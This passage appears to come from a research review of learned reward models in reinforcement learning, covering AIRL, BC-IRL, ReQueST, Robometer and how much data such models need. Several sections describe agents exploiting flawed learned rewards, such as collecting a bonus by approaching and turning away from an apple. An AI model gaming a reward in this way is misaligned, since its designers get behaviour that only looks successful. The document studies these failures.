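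*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) varies the source of the data rather than the amount, and uses RUDDER to redistribute a penalty instead of a reward. In its driving simulator, a monitor stops the recording when the car gets too close to another vehicle, and that moment receives a cost of 1. RUDDER redistributes the cost, and a policy then learns from the recordings alone, with a limit on its expected cost.

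With 5,000 recorded episodes per environment, the method cut safety violations roughly fivefold in driving and in a robot-arm task. In driving, the reduction held whether the episodes came from trained agents, random actions or an equal mix. Random data probably worked because a random driver often gets too close to other cars, so the data contains many of the events the model needs to learn from. In LunarLander, by contrast, random play almost never produces a good landing.

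Gelo and colleagues also extend RUDDER's guarantee to the best safe policy, but their proof sums costs without discounting. With γ = 0.99, moving a cost from step 50 to step 10 raises its weight from about 0.61 to 0.90, so the guarantee may not hold exactly for agents that discount.

### When the agent outgrows the data

Random episodes contain few of the states that a skilled agent visits. As an ARES agent improves, the nearest stored pair may come from a robot that was about to fall over, but ARES uses that pair's score anyway. SECRET defaults to zero potential for states missing from its data, but ARES has no such default, so a small random dataset could help an agent at first and mislead it later. This may partly explain why random data gave worse results overall than data from learning agents.

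A neural network that computes rewards directly has a similar problem. *SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on expert demonstrations to give higher rewards to states and actions the expert visits often. With ten demonstrations of a simple maze task, the model also gave high rewards in places the expert had never been.

To correct this, Azad and colleagues added random noise to the demonstrated states and actions and trained the model to give these altered copies lower rewards the further they were from the originals. In a robot-hand task, a model without this training gave nearly the same total reward to expert episodes and noisy versions of them, while the corrected model gave the originals clearly higher totals. Because the correction works only near the demonstrations, they recommend their method for agents that learn from recordings and warn that an exploring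 agent could still find rewards that are too high. ARES agents explore, and ARES does not reduce a reward when the nearest stored pair is far away.

### How many returns are enough

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated how many episodes a learner needs when each has only one label for its total return. Their algorithm learns its whole policy from recordings, so the results apply to ARES only by analogy. If an episode has H steps that each earn between 0 and 1, the number of episodes that guarantees a policy within ε of the best return grows roughly as

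CH⁴/ε²

C measures how well the data covers good behaviour. It is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a given state and how often the recorded agent does. If the best policy takes a certain step in every episode and a random agent takes it in one episode in 1,000, C is at least 1,000. The guarantee then requires at least 1,000 times as many episodes as it would with data from the best policy.

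When the data includes only each episode's total reward, some tasks require on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes whatever the algorithm, even with good coverage. The known minimum is H³/ε² when the data includes a reward for every step, so having only the total adds a factor of H. If the aim is to come within a fixed percentage of the highest possible return, ε is proportional to H. Doubling the episode length H then quadruples the number of episodes required with only totals, but only doubles the minimum with a reward for every step.

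These results apply to the hardest tasks and do not predict how many episodes ARES needs for Hopper. They also assume that the return is a sum of separate rewards, so a partly successful episode still receives some reward.

If an episode counts as a success only when every stage goes right, the problem can be far harder. Ren and Xie constructed a task that works like a combination lock, with two options at each of H stages. They proved that reaching a modest level of performance can require at least 2^(H−2) episodes, or 262,144 for 20 stages. This holds even when the data covers every correct choice well, because almost no recorded episode gets all of them right.

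SECRET's three-switch maze has a little of this all-or-nothing structure. In Hopper, an episode that lasts slightly longer usually earns slightly more, so even a random agent's failures help train the model. The 2,000 random steps that were enough to beat delayed reward in Hopper are therefore a poor guide to how much data is needed in tasks where nearly every random episode earns the same return.

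## BC-IRL and ReQueST, where the learned reward replaces the environment's own

BC-IRL, which infers rewards from demonstrations, and ReQueST, which learns them from human feedback, train agents on a learned reward alone, as ARES does. Without the true reward to correct the agent, a shortage of data is riskier than it was for SECRET. With as few as five demonstrations, BC-IRL's rewards trained a robot arm to succeed almost every time on goals like those demonstrated. The arm succeeded less often on more distant goals, even with 100 demonstrations. ReQueST's agents stopped improving after about 250 pieces of feedback.

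### How a small average error can ruin a policy

Without the guarantee of potential-based shaping, an agent that maximizes the learned reward can learn behavior that the model mistakenly scores highly, so further training can make the agent worse.

*The Perils of Optimising Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) argues that a reward model can have low error on its training distribution and still produce a poor policy when optimised. A made-up choice between three actions illustrates this.

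| Action | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 39% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1% | 0 | 1 |

The model is wrong only about C, so its average error on the data is 0.01. An agent that optimises the learned reward takes C every time and gets a true reward of 0, when it could have got 0.8. An agent that also received the true reward would learn after a few tries that C gives no reward.

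Whether a low error is low enough depends on how well the data covers what the agent ends up doing. If the average error on the data is ε, the average error on the steps that a policy π takes is at most

ε × max [d_π(s, a) ÷ D(s, a)]

Here d_π(s, a) is the share of the policy's steps that take action a in state s, D(s, a) is the same share in the data, and the maximum is over all states and actions. For a policy that always takes C, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. The limit is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so it doesn't rule out complete failure.

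To make C look better than A, the model has to overrate C by more than 0.8, which adds at least 0.008 to the average error. Underrating A instead would add far more, so an average error below 0.008 would be safe. If C made up only 0.1% of the data, the error would have to be below 0.0008, and if C never appeared, even zero error on the data would not guarantee that the model ranks A above C. The danger arises when the optimised policy often takes steps that the data rarely includes.

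Ranking accuracy has a similar weakness. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) considers an evaluator that ranks K policies on each of many tasks and picks the one it ranks highest. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the evaluator orders a share A of all pairs correctly, the average loss per task can be as high as

min(1, (1 − A) × K(K − 1)/2)

Five policies make ten pairs, so an evaluator with 96% accuracy gets an average of 0.4 pairs wrong per task. In the worst case, it makes one mistake on two tasks in five, and each mistake ranks a runner-up that achieves almost nothing above the best policy. The average loss is then 0.4.

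The same gap appears in language models, where Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on the RewardBench2 benchmark poorly predicted which reward model would train the better language model. Razin and colleagues point out that such benchmarks can mislead because the outputs they contain may differ from those of the model being trained.

A large error in a learned reward can also be harmless. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained a reward model on an expert's moves in a small grid world and then added a second goal, which distorted the model's outputs. Policies trained on the learned reward still earned almost the same returns as policies trained on the true one. But the model would fail completely in another environment where its mistakes mattered.

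### Good agents trained alongside bad rewards

Researchers often train an agent and its reward model together, then judge the reward model by how well that agent performs. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested reward models more strictly by freezing them and using them to train new agents from scratch.

Their reward models learned from comparisons in which a simulated judge that knew the true reward chose the better of two short clips of the agent's behaviour. The model learned to give the chosen clip a higher total reward. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the team varied how long the first agent trained while it produced the clips, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, but kept the number of comparisons the same.

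With more training, the first agents did better but the new agents did worse. The clips from the longest runs came mostly from an agent that was already good at running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model therefore had little data on the transition from bad running to good, which a new agent has to go through. They did not find this effect in their simpler grid environments.

A related failure occurred in one of those grids, which has two rooms and gives reward only in the inner one. The first agents mostly stayed there, so the reward model had little data about the outer room and sometimes scored squares there higher than any square inside. Some new agents went to those outer squares and earned almost nothing. When the team averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the agent trained alongside the reward. The first agents performed about the same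 with one model as with five, so their results would not have revealed the problem.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an expert's demonstrations, and a new agent can then train on this reward. Copying the expert's actions directly is simpler but gives the agent little guidance in situations the expert never faced. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns from drivers on a closed test track and then has to drive on city streets.

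Many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any demonstration, because it makes every policy equally good. Adding a potential-based shaping reward doesn't change the best policy, so the expert's behaviour can't show whether the inferred reward includes one.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) explains why this matters when the environment changes. Suppose moving left brings an agent closer to its goal, and the inferred reward gives a bonus for the action "left". This works well in the original environment, but if someone reverses the controls, the same bonus rewards the agent for moving away from the goal.

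*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that using fewer demonstrations may make the inferred reward too inaccurate to apply beyond them. Using fewer is tempting because a good reward should generalize.

### How AIRL fits a reward

Fu and colleagues proposed AIRL, short for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. It trains an agent together with a second network, the discriminator, which estimates whether a step came from the expert or from the agent. The discriminator's output is

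D = exp(f) ÷ (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and f is a learned score. The agent's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which is positive if the step looks more like the expert's than the agent's.

Suppose exp(f) is 0.6 for some action and the agent takes that action 20% of the time. Then D = 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. As the agent takes the action more often, D falls, and when the agent takes it 60% of the time, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero. The program alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the agent until the discriminator can no longer tell the agent's behavior from the demonstrations.

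To obtain a reward that transfers, AIRL splits the score into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms with h have the form of a shaping reward and are meant to absorb anything specific to the original environment. New agents train only on g, which depends on the state alone. Fu and colleagues proved that g can match the true reward, apart from a constant, if the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment has no randomness. Their proof applies to a fully trained discriminator and does not cover how many demonstrations are needed to train one.

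### How BC-IRL fits a reward

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, argue that methods like AIRL overfit, because they learn to give high rewards near the demonstrations and low rewards everywhere else. BC-IRL instead judges a reward by the policy it produces. It repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and PPO updates its policy using the current learned reward.
2. The program compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's in the states the expert visited. The loss is the average squared difference.
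3. The program calculates how each parameter of the reward affected the policy update, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

If the expert moved a joint at a speed of 0.5 and the updated policy chooses 0.3, the loss for that action is 0.04. The program then changes the reward so that the update would have brought the policy closer to 0.5. Because the agent explores as it learns, the reward also has to be useful in states the demonstrations don't include.

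Szot and colleagues illustrated the difference with a dot that has five steps to reach the centre of a square. They gave both methods four demonstrations, one from each corner. AIRL's reward formed an X along the four demonstrated paths, while BC-IRL's rose towards the centre from every direction. They then trained new agents from other starting points for 5 million steps. The average squared distance from the goal at the end was 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.53 with AIRL's.

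After 15 million steps, agents trained on AIRL's reward came within a squared distance of 0.08 of the goal, even though they never received the true reward. The poor reward slowed their learning but didn't prevent it, because all four demonstrations ended at the goal and so AIRL's reward was still highest near it.

### From 100 demonstrations to five

The main test used a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had 20 steps to move its tip to within 10 centimetres of a goal. The goals in the demonstrations lay in a 20-centimetre cube. Szot and colleagues then used the learned rewards to train new agents from scratch, with goals from the same cube or from a 40- or 55-centimetre one. The original cube overlaps with only an eighth of the 40-centimetre cube and about 5% of the 55-centimetre cube.

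The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with the standard deviation across three training runs for the larger cubes.

| Demonstrations | BC-IRL, 20 cm | BC-IRL, 40 cm | BC-IRL, 55 cm | AIRL, 20 cm | AIRL, 40 cm | AIRL, 55 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 0.38 ± 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.91 ± 0.16 | 0.70 ± 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.88 ± 0.09 | 0.40 ± 0.05 |
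| 25 | 0.99 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.56 ± 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.42 ± 0.02 |

In the original cube, five demonstrations worked as well as 100 for both methods. In the 40-centimetre cube, AIRL's success rate fell from 0.93 to 0.84, while BC-IRL with five demonstrations still succeeded almost every time.

The results for the largest cube are harder to interpret. Szot and colleagues write that fewer demonstrations hurt both methods there, but AIRL's success rate rose from 0.38 with 100 demonstrations to 0.42 with five. BC-IRL's fell from 0.76 with 100 demonstrations to 0.56 with 25, then rose to 0.69 with five. Each figure comes from only three runs, and even the fall to 0.56 is less than twice its standard error, so chance could explain it. Elsewhere the paper reports 0.34 for AIRL with 100 demonstrations in what appears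 to be the same test, so differences of a few points mean little.

AIRL's fall in the 40-centimetre cube is the best evidence that a shortage of demonstrations did harm. The fall is about 2.7 times its standard error, which is suggestive with so few runs. AIRL's success on the original goals stayed between 0.95 and 0.97, so testing only in the source domain can hide a shortage of data.

It can also hide a lack of variety that more demonstrations would not fix. With 100 demonstrations, AIRL succeeded on 96% of attempts in the original cube and 38% in the largest. All 100 demonstrations had goals in the original cube, so adding more like them gave AIRL little information about distant goals.

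A learned reward can even damage a policy that already works. In a separate test, Szot and colleagues used only goals and starting positions outside the region covered by the demonstrations. In the easiest version, the policy that AIRL had trained alongside its reward succeeded on 74% of attempts without further training. After more training on that reward, it succeeded on only 5%. New agents trained from scratch on the same reward succeeded almost every time, so the reward was usable and something about continuing from the old policy went wrong. Without the true reward, the agents could not detect that they were getting worse.

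Szot and colleagues used a single demonstration for a second robot, which had three fingers that each had to reach a target. When the starting position changed slightly, agents with BC-IRL's reward ended about half as far from the target as agents with AIRL's. Each attempt lasted only five steps, so one demonstration may not be enough for longer tasks.

### ReQueST and its reward sketches

Demonstrations give the reward model examples of success but little information about mistakes. ReQueST lets people judge both without an agent making the mistakes in the real environment. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested it in a simulated 3D arena where an agent eats up to three apples. One apple is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent can fall off the edge.

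ReQueST first trains a dynamics model, a network that predicts what the agent would see after a given series of actions. Twenty paid contractors explored the arena for a total of 160 hours and recorded 15,000 trajectories, avoiding the edge as well as they could. The model could then generate videos of simulated behaviour, including falls.

Next, a contractor watched short clips of these videos and drew a reward sketch for each, a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to its lowest value near the edge. A reward model learned to predict the height of the curve from a single image.

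The first 500 sketches covered clips of random actions. For another 200, the program searched for sequences of actions that the reward model scored as high or as low as possible. This search could find useless behavior that the model rewarded highly, and the contractor could correct the score before any agent exploited it. The 700 sketches took about 10 hours of human work.

The agent that used these models planned its actions instead of learning a policy. It simulated 128 random sequences of 100 actions, chose the one with the highest predicted reward, carried out the first 50 actions, and then planned again.

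In the arena with an edge, this agent ate two of the three apples on average, while an agent that moved at random ate about one. A standard agent trained on the true reward ate all three but fell off more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, and all of them were mistakes by the contractors.

A learned reward can also be safer than the environment's own. In another version of the arena, the distance between two blocks determined the reward for standard agents, so these agents learned to push the blocks apart instead of eating apples. ReQueST's agent, whose learned reward didn't depend on the blocks in this way, was the only one that could do the task.

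### How many sketches were enough

Rahtz and colleagues varied the amount of data for each model separately. They trained the reward model on different fractions of the sketches and measured the median number of apples eaten in 100 test episodes, over ten random seeds. Performance fell gradually with less data and levelled off above roughly 250 sketches. At the contractor's pace, 250 sketches take four to six hours.

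This number is small partly because each sketch provides many reward values. A sketch covers up to 50 moments, so 250 sketches provide around 10,000 values. ARES, by comparison, gets only one return from each recorded episode.

Rahtz and colleagues also tried simpler feedback, in which people labelled moments as good, unsafe or neutral and used "good" only when the agent ate an apple. Only about ten of the 500 random clips showed this, and the resulting agent ate barely one apple per episode. With sketches, every clip in which the agent approached an apple was informative, even if the agent never reached it.

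The levelling off doesn't prove that 250 sketches were enough to train the reward model. Rahtz and colleagues traced many of the agent's failures to the dynamics model, whose images could blur or show apples fading in and out. More sketches can't fix this, so with a better dynamics model the agent might have kept improving beyond 250. The agent's reward also included a hand-written bonus of 100 points for eating an apple, triggered when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped. Agents sometimes earned it by walking up to an apple and turning away.

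For the dynamics model, the team generated 100,000 trajectories of random actions and trained 20 models on between 1,000 and 100,000 of them. Apart from one model that failed to train properly, prediction error fell smoothly as the data increased. It roughly followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in data reduced the error by a similar proportion. These results don't show how many human trajectories an agent needs, because the models learned from random actions rather than human exploration and the team did not measure how agents would perform with them.

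The reward model's error on held-out sketches poorly predicted how many apples the agent ate. Rahtz and colleagues suggest that the sketched clips did not represent the situations the agent later encountered, and that small inaccuracies in the sketches could prevent the bonus from being triggered. They chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the arena instead, which a real-world project might not be able to do safely.

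### Later work with few demonstrations

A single demonstration can be enough if the agent also has plenty of other data. *From Novelty to Imitation* (Chaudhary and Behera, 2025) presents ReLOAD, which learns a reward from one successful trajectory and uses it to label a large set of recordings. An agent then learns from the labelled recordings without acting in the environment.

ReLOAD uses two networks that convert each step into a list of numbers. The first has fixed random weights. The second learns to reproduce the first's output, using only steps from the demonstration. Its error tends to be small on similar steps and larger on unfamiliar ones, so ReLOAD uses the negative squared error as the reward.

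Across nine datasets of simulated walking and running robots, agents scored a total of 733.2 with one demonstration and 737.2 with five. The same learning algorithm scored 692.4 with the true rewards. Three other methods also gained little from the extra demonstrations, about 3 to 7 points in total.

The amount of unlabelled data could matter more than the number of demonstrations. On one dataset for the hopping robot, cutting the recordings to a tenth reduced ReLOAD's score from 78.7 to 63.8, while going from one demonstration to five made no difference. The recordings also limit the damage a wrong reward can do, because the agent can't reach states where the reward model had no data. Chaudhary and Behera did not test the rewards in changed environments, and they used the true reward to select the best trajectory as the demonstration. Someone without a true reward would need another way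 to identify a good demonstration.

For rewards that have to work in new environments, it matters where the demonstrations come from. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learning program choose the environment for each demonstration. They proved that the resulting policy's loss in a new environment is at most roughly

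a/N + b

where N is the number of demonstrations, a depends on how many separate aspects of the reward the available environments can reveal, and b depends on aspects that matter in the new environment but that none of the available ones can reveal. If a is 2 and b is 0.3, going from 20 demonstrations to 100 reduces the limit from 0.4 to 0.32. No number of demonstrations guarantees a loss below 0.3, but adding a different kind of environment might. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is simpler than the rewards that BC-IRL and AIRL learn, but a similar limit could explain why AIRL did poorly in the largest cube even with 100 demonstrations.

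Villin and colleagues tested their method on sets of 100 small mazes with the same reward but different walls. The program chose the maze predicted to reveal the most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. With 20 demonstrations, its worst result across the 100 mazes matched that of a program that took the mazes in turn and used 100 demonstrations.

Some of the most useful mazes had walls blocking every goal. In these mazes, the expert wandered evenly through the squares it could reach, which showed that none of those squares was worth more than another. This only works if the expert chooses at random when no option is better than another, as the method assumes. In another test, where every method had 100 demonstrations, rewards learned from a single fixed environment led to about twice the loss in unfamiliar environments as rewards learned from chosen environments.

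## Robot reward models adapted with five to thirty trajectories

AIRL, BC-IRL and ReQueST each learned the reward for a single task from scratch. Another way to save data is to train one reward model on many robots and tasks, then adapt it to a new task with a few extra trajectories. In the most detailed test of this approach, five to ten trajectories per task improved the reward model, but twenty or thirty could leave it worse than before adaptation. On one task, training with the unadapted model's rewards ruined a robot policy that had succeeded in almost half of its attempts.

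### Pretraining on a million trajectories

Robometer, the reward model behind the wrong-drawer failures described earlier, is one such general model. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*ROBOMETER*, 2026) trained it on 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people in kitchens. They counted each pairing of a video with an instruction as one trajectory, so a scene filmed by two cameras can count twice.

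Robometer is built on Qwen3-VL, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model already trained on large amounts of images and text. Robometer takes a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the table", and eight frames from a video, and predicts the robot's progress on the task at each frame, from 0 to 1.

For a successful demonstration, the training target at frame t of T is t/T, so a frame halfway through gets 0.5. This rule doesn't work for failures, because a robot that lifts a cup and then drops it makes progress and loses it. Most datasets don't record how much progress the robot had made at each moment.

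Liang and colleagues therefore added a second training task that needs no progress labels. The model sees two videos and predicts which one shows the instruction carried out better. Some pairs combine a success with a failure at the same task, and others combine videos of two different tasks. A third kind pairs a video with a copy that runs partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work. All these pairs can be made automatically, without anyone comparing the videos.

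The model also predicts whether the task is complete at each frame. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_preference + L_progress + L_success

Training Robometer took about two days on four high-end graphics processors. Most of the data came from existing public datasets, and the finished model is free to download. Pretraining therefore lets many users share the source domain that supplies most of the data. A laboratory that adapts Robometer with 50 of its own trajectories adds about 0.005% to the model's training data.

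### How much pretraining saves

To measure the benefit of pretraining, Liang and colleagues adapted both Robometer and the original Qwen3-VL to RoboFAC, a dataset of 10,722 trajectories, most of them failures. The table includes two measures of accuracy. Progress correlation measures how steadily the predicted progress rises during a successful video. The ranking score, Kendall's τ, is 1 if a model puts every pair of attempts in the right order, −1 if it gets every pair wrong and about 0 if it orders them at random.

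| Starting model | Trained on RoboFAC? | Progress correlation | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | No | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-VL | Yes | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Robometer | Yes | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Even with access to almost 11,000 trajectories from the new domain, Qwen3-VL ranked attempts only slightly better than chance. Robometer did better without any of them. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because Qwen3-VL might have caught up with longer training. Robometer's adaptation lasted 500 steps with eight examples each, and if Qwen3-VL's did too, it trained on at most 4,000 examples.

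Liang and colleagues also trained a smaller network on the same million trajectories as Robometer, but without starting from a vision-language model. On videos from laboratories that neither model had seen, its ranking score was 0.01, against 0.64 for Robometer. The two networks also differ in size and design, but the result suggests that much of Robometer's data efficiency comes from Qwen3-VL's earlier training on images and text.

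### Why successes alone are not enough

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, but an agent fails often during training, and its reward model has to recognise those failures. In a simulated benchmark, Liang and colleagues trained one model on 1,709 successful demonstrations to predict progress. They then added comparisons between videos, and finally 1,929 failures.

| Training | Progress correlation | Ranking score | Average gap between successes and failures |
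|---|---|---|---|
| Successes, progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Successes, with comparisons | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Successes and failures | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

The progress correlation was high in all three cases, so a test on successful videos alone would have missed most of the improvement. Adding the failures also doubled the dataset, so part of the gain may come from having more data of any kind.

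On two new simulated tasks, agents also learned fastest with the reward model trained on failures. They needed a quarter to half as much experience as agents rewarded only for success.

Examples of failure can also be made from successful episodes. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained models to score a whole episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). They paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, with an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short, before the task was finished.

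With all of these artificial failures in its training data, the smaller of the two RoboReward models had an average error of 0.85 points on the five-point scale. The error rose to 1.08 without the shortened videos and to 1.45 without any artificial failures. The base model, Qwen3-VL, had an error of 1.03 before this training, so training on a set dominated by successes made it worse.

That set did contain real failures among its more than 7,000 trajectories, all from one type of robot. On new videos of this robot, the error was about 0.8 with or without the artificial failures. The model learned from the real failures to judge that robot but not others.

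Some recent projects collect or generate failures on a large scale. *DenseReward* (2026) uses 26,579 episodes that include collisions, missed grasps and dropped objects, and *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) has 29,500 annotated trajectories from 50 simulated tasks. For a laboratory with one robot and a new task, it is more practical to ask how few failures are enough to adapt an existing model.

### Four ways to collect failures

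Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, adapted Robometer to five tabletop tasks for a robot arm: putting a spoon on a plate, putting tape in a box, taking the lid off a pot, pouring from a cup and stacking cups. They compared four sources of failures.

| Source | How they made the trajectories | Number per task |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-guided | An operator moves the arm through a failure, puts the objects back and has the arm replay the motion | 5 |
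| Policy rollouts | The arm attempts the task with π₀, a pretrained robot policy | 20 |
| Human video | A person fails the task by hand | 20 |
| Simulation | A program alters a successful demonstration, for instance by opening the gripper too early | 30 |

Each set except the policy rollouts includes one success, so the five hand-guided trajectories are four failures and one success. People scored the real trajectories from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, while the simulator scored its own automatically. For a failure, this score gives the reward model only the robot's progress as of the last frame.

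The team adapted a separate copy of Robometer on data from each source, using all five tasks together, so five trajectories per task means 25 in total. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Every copy was trained on the same successful robot demonstrations, so the copies differed mainly in the failures they were trained on.

To test the reward models, they recorded 250 new attempts by two other robot policies, 50 per task, and had people score them. They measured how well each model ranked the attempts and distinguished successes from failures.

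### When more data made the model worse

With five trajectories per task, adapting Robometer on any of the four data sources improved it. Hand-guided failures helped most. Human videos came second, ahead of policy rollouts, even though they show a hand instead of a robot. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues then added more of the data that is easier to collect. The table describes the curves they plotted.

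| Source | 5 per task | 10 per task | 20 per task | 25–30 per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-guided | Best at this size | – | – | – |
| Policy rollouts | Better than unadapted | As good as 5 hand-guided | Worse than unadapted | – |
| Human video | Better than unadapted | Little change | Little change | – |
| Simulation | Better than unadapted | Better still | Declining | Worse than unadapted |

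Ten policy rollouts were as good as five hand-guided trajectories, but probably saved no work. Each rollout takes about half as long to collect, so the two sets take about the same time, and there are twice as many videos to score with rollouts.

The harm from more data is harder to explain. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues trained for three steps per trajectory, so larger datasets also meant longer training. If we count only the trajectories from one source, 5 per task gives 75 steps, 20 gives 300 and 30 gives 450. With more steps, the model can move further from its pretrained state and lose some of what it had learned. The team acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

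Two of their results suggest that training length is not the whole explanation. Training on twenty human videos per task took as many steps as training on twenty policy rollouts, but only the rollouts made the model worse than it was before adaptation. The simulated failures also came in two versions with the same episodes, one with realistic images and one with plain, untextured objects. At five episodes per task, the two versions were equally useful. At ten, the realistic version improved the model further, while the plain version made it worse than the unadapted model. The number of steps was the same, so the difference must come from the data, although the two versions also used different simulators. Long training may therefore do harm mainly when the data is a poor match for the real task.

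The quality of the extra rollouts could matter too. Each larger dataset contained all of the smaller one, so if the last ten rollouts per task were misleading, every model trained on twenty per task would have learned from them. SECRET also did slightly worse with its largest dataset, probably by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the decline here, because two of the three scaled-up sources ended below the unadapted model. Training on five trajectories per task for 300 steps, or on twenty for 75, would show how much of the decline comes from training length.

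### Training a real robot with the adapted rewards

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues then used the rewards to improve π₀ on three of the tasks. They used DSRL, a learning algorithm that leaves π₀ unchanged and trains a small policy to choose the random noise that π₀ turns into movements. For each source, they used the amount of data that had done best on the 250 test attempts, which was five trajectories per task for hand-guided failures and ten for the others. They tested each trained policy 20 times on each task.

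The average success rate was 40% with the unadapted reward and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted rewards. Hand-guided failures gave the highest average. The best and worst adapted rewards differed by only 8 successes in 60 attempts, which is too small a difference to show which source is better, but the sources that were easier to collect were at least competitive with the others.

Training with the unadapted reward led to 80% success at removing the lid, where the adapted rewards gave 70% to 100%, and to 35% at pouring. But at stacking cups, it reduced success from 45% (9 of 20 attempts) to 5% (1 of 20). A drop this large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But the paper appears to report only one training run for each reward and task, so a second run might have turned out differently.

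Cup stacking alone accounts for much of the difference in the averages. If an adapted reward had kept cup stacking at 45% and changed nothing else, the average would have risen from 40% to 53%.

The unadapted Robometer predicted about 0.5 progress on cup stacking before any cup had moved. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues suggest that it was responding to how the scene looked rather than to what the robot did. In one failed pouring attempt, its prediction rose to 0.77 because the cup was moving, while a person rated the attempt 0.4.

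### How a wrong reward can outweigh a correct one

The robot's reward at each step was the sum of two parts:

reward = human success signal + predicted progress

The success signal was −1 at every step except the end of an episode a person had marked as successful, where it was 0. On its own, this signal rewards the robot for finishing as early as possible. Predicted progress was between 0 and 1.

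The sum of the rewards can still favour the wrong behaviour, even though the robot received a correct success signal. In this example with invented numbers, later rewards count in full. One policy leaves the cups alone for 50 steps, and the reward model predicts 0.5 progress throughout. Another stacks the cups in 40 steps, but the arm blocks the view, so the model predicts 0.2 until the last step and then 1.

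| Policy | Success signal alone | With predicted progress |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the cups alone | −50 | −25 |
| Stacks the cups | −39 | −30.2 |

With the success signal alone, stacking gives the robot a higher return than doing nothing. Adding predicted progress reverses that order. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to do this, but the guarantee doesn't apply here because the robot collects the predicted progress again at every step.

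The paper doesn't report how the predictions changed while the robot was learning to stack cups, so the example shows only how such harm can arise. Each training run was limited to 10,000 steps, and the policy might have recovered with more training, but unlike with SECRET, there is no theoretical reason to expect it.

### The missing vanilla agent

All of these training runs added a learned reward to the human success signal, so the experiment shows that adapted rewards were better than the unadapted one, but not that any of them was better than the success signal alone.

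Other results show that this comparison matters. Lee and colleagues used the same learning algorithm with a different robot arm and policy, and gave a reward only at the end of each episode.

| Source of reward | Placing a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Human success label | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

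A human success label alone produced large gains and worked better than either reward model. Much of the improvement in the experiment with adapted rewards could also have come from the human signal. RoboReward is still useful when nobody is available to judge every episode.

A good reward model also appears to help agents beyond what a success signal provides. Besides the simulated tasks where agents learned two to four times as fast, Liang and colleagues trained a small robot arm entirely from recordings of successes and failures. On both tasks, its success rate with Robometer's rewards averaged 2.4 times the best result from either RoboReward or the success signal alone. They did not adapt Robometer to this arm, which was missing from its training data.

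### Whether offline accuracy predicts a robot's success

Training a robot with each candidate reward model is expensive, so researchers want to choose one by its accuracy on recorded videos. Two of these papers tested whether this works and got different results.

Lee and colleagues tested copies of a reward model from different stages of its training, along with the vision-language model it started from. They measured each model's error on held-out episodes of three simulated tasks, then trained policies on its rewards. The correlation between the models' accuracy and the policies' success was 0.83, and they concluded that offline accuracy is an effective guide to policy success.

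Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared five reward models on three tasks, giving 15 combinations of reward and task. The correlation between ranking accuracy and the robot's success was 0.40 (p = 0.139). If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 14% of the time. How well the reward models told successes from failures had a weaker correlation with the robot's success, at 0.24 (p = 0.391).

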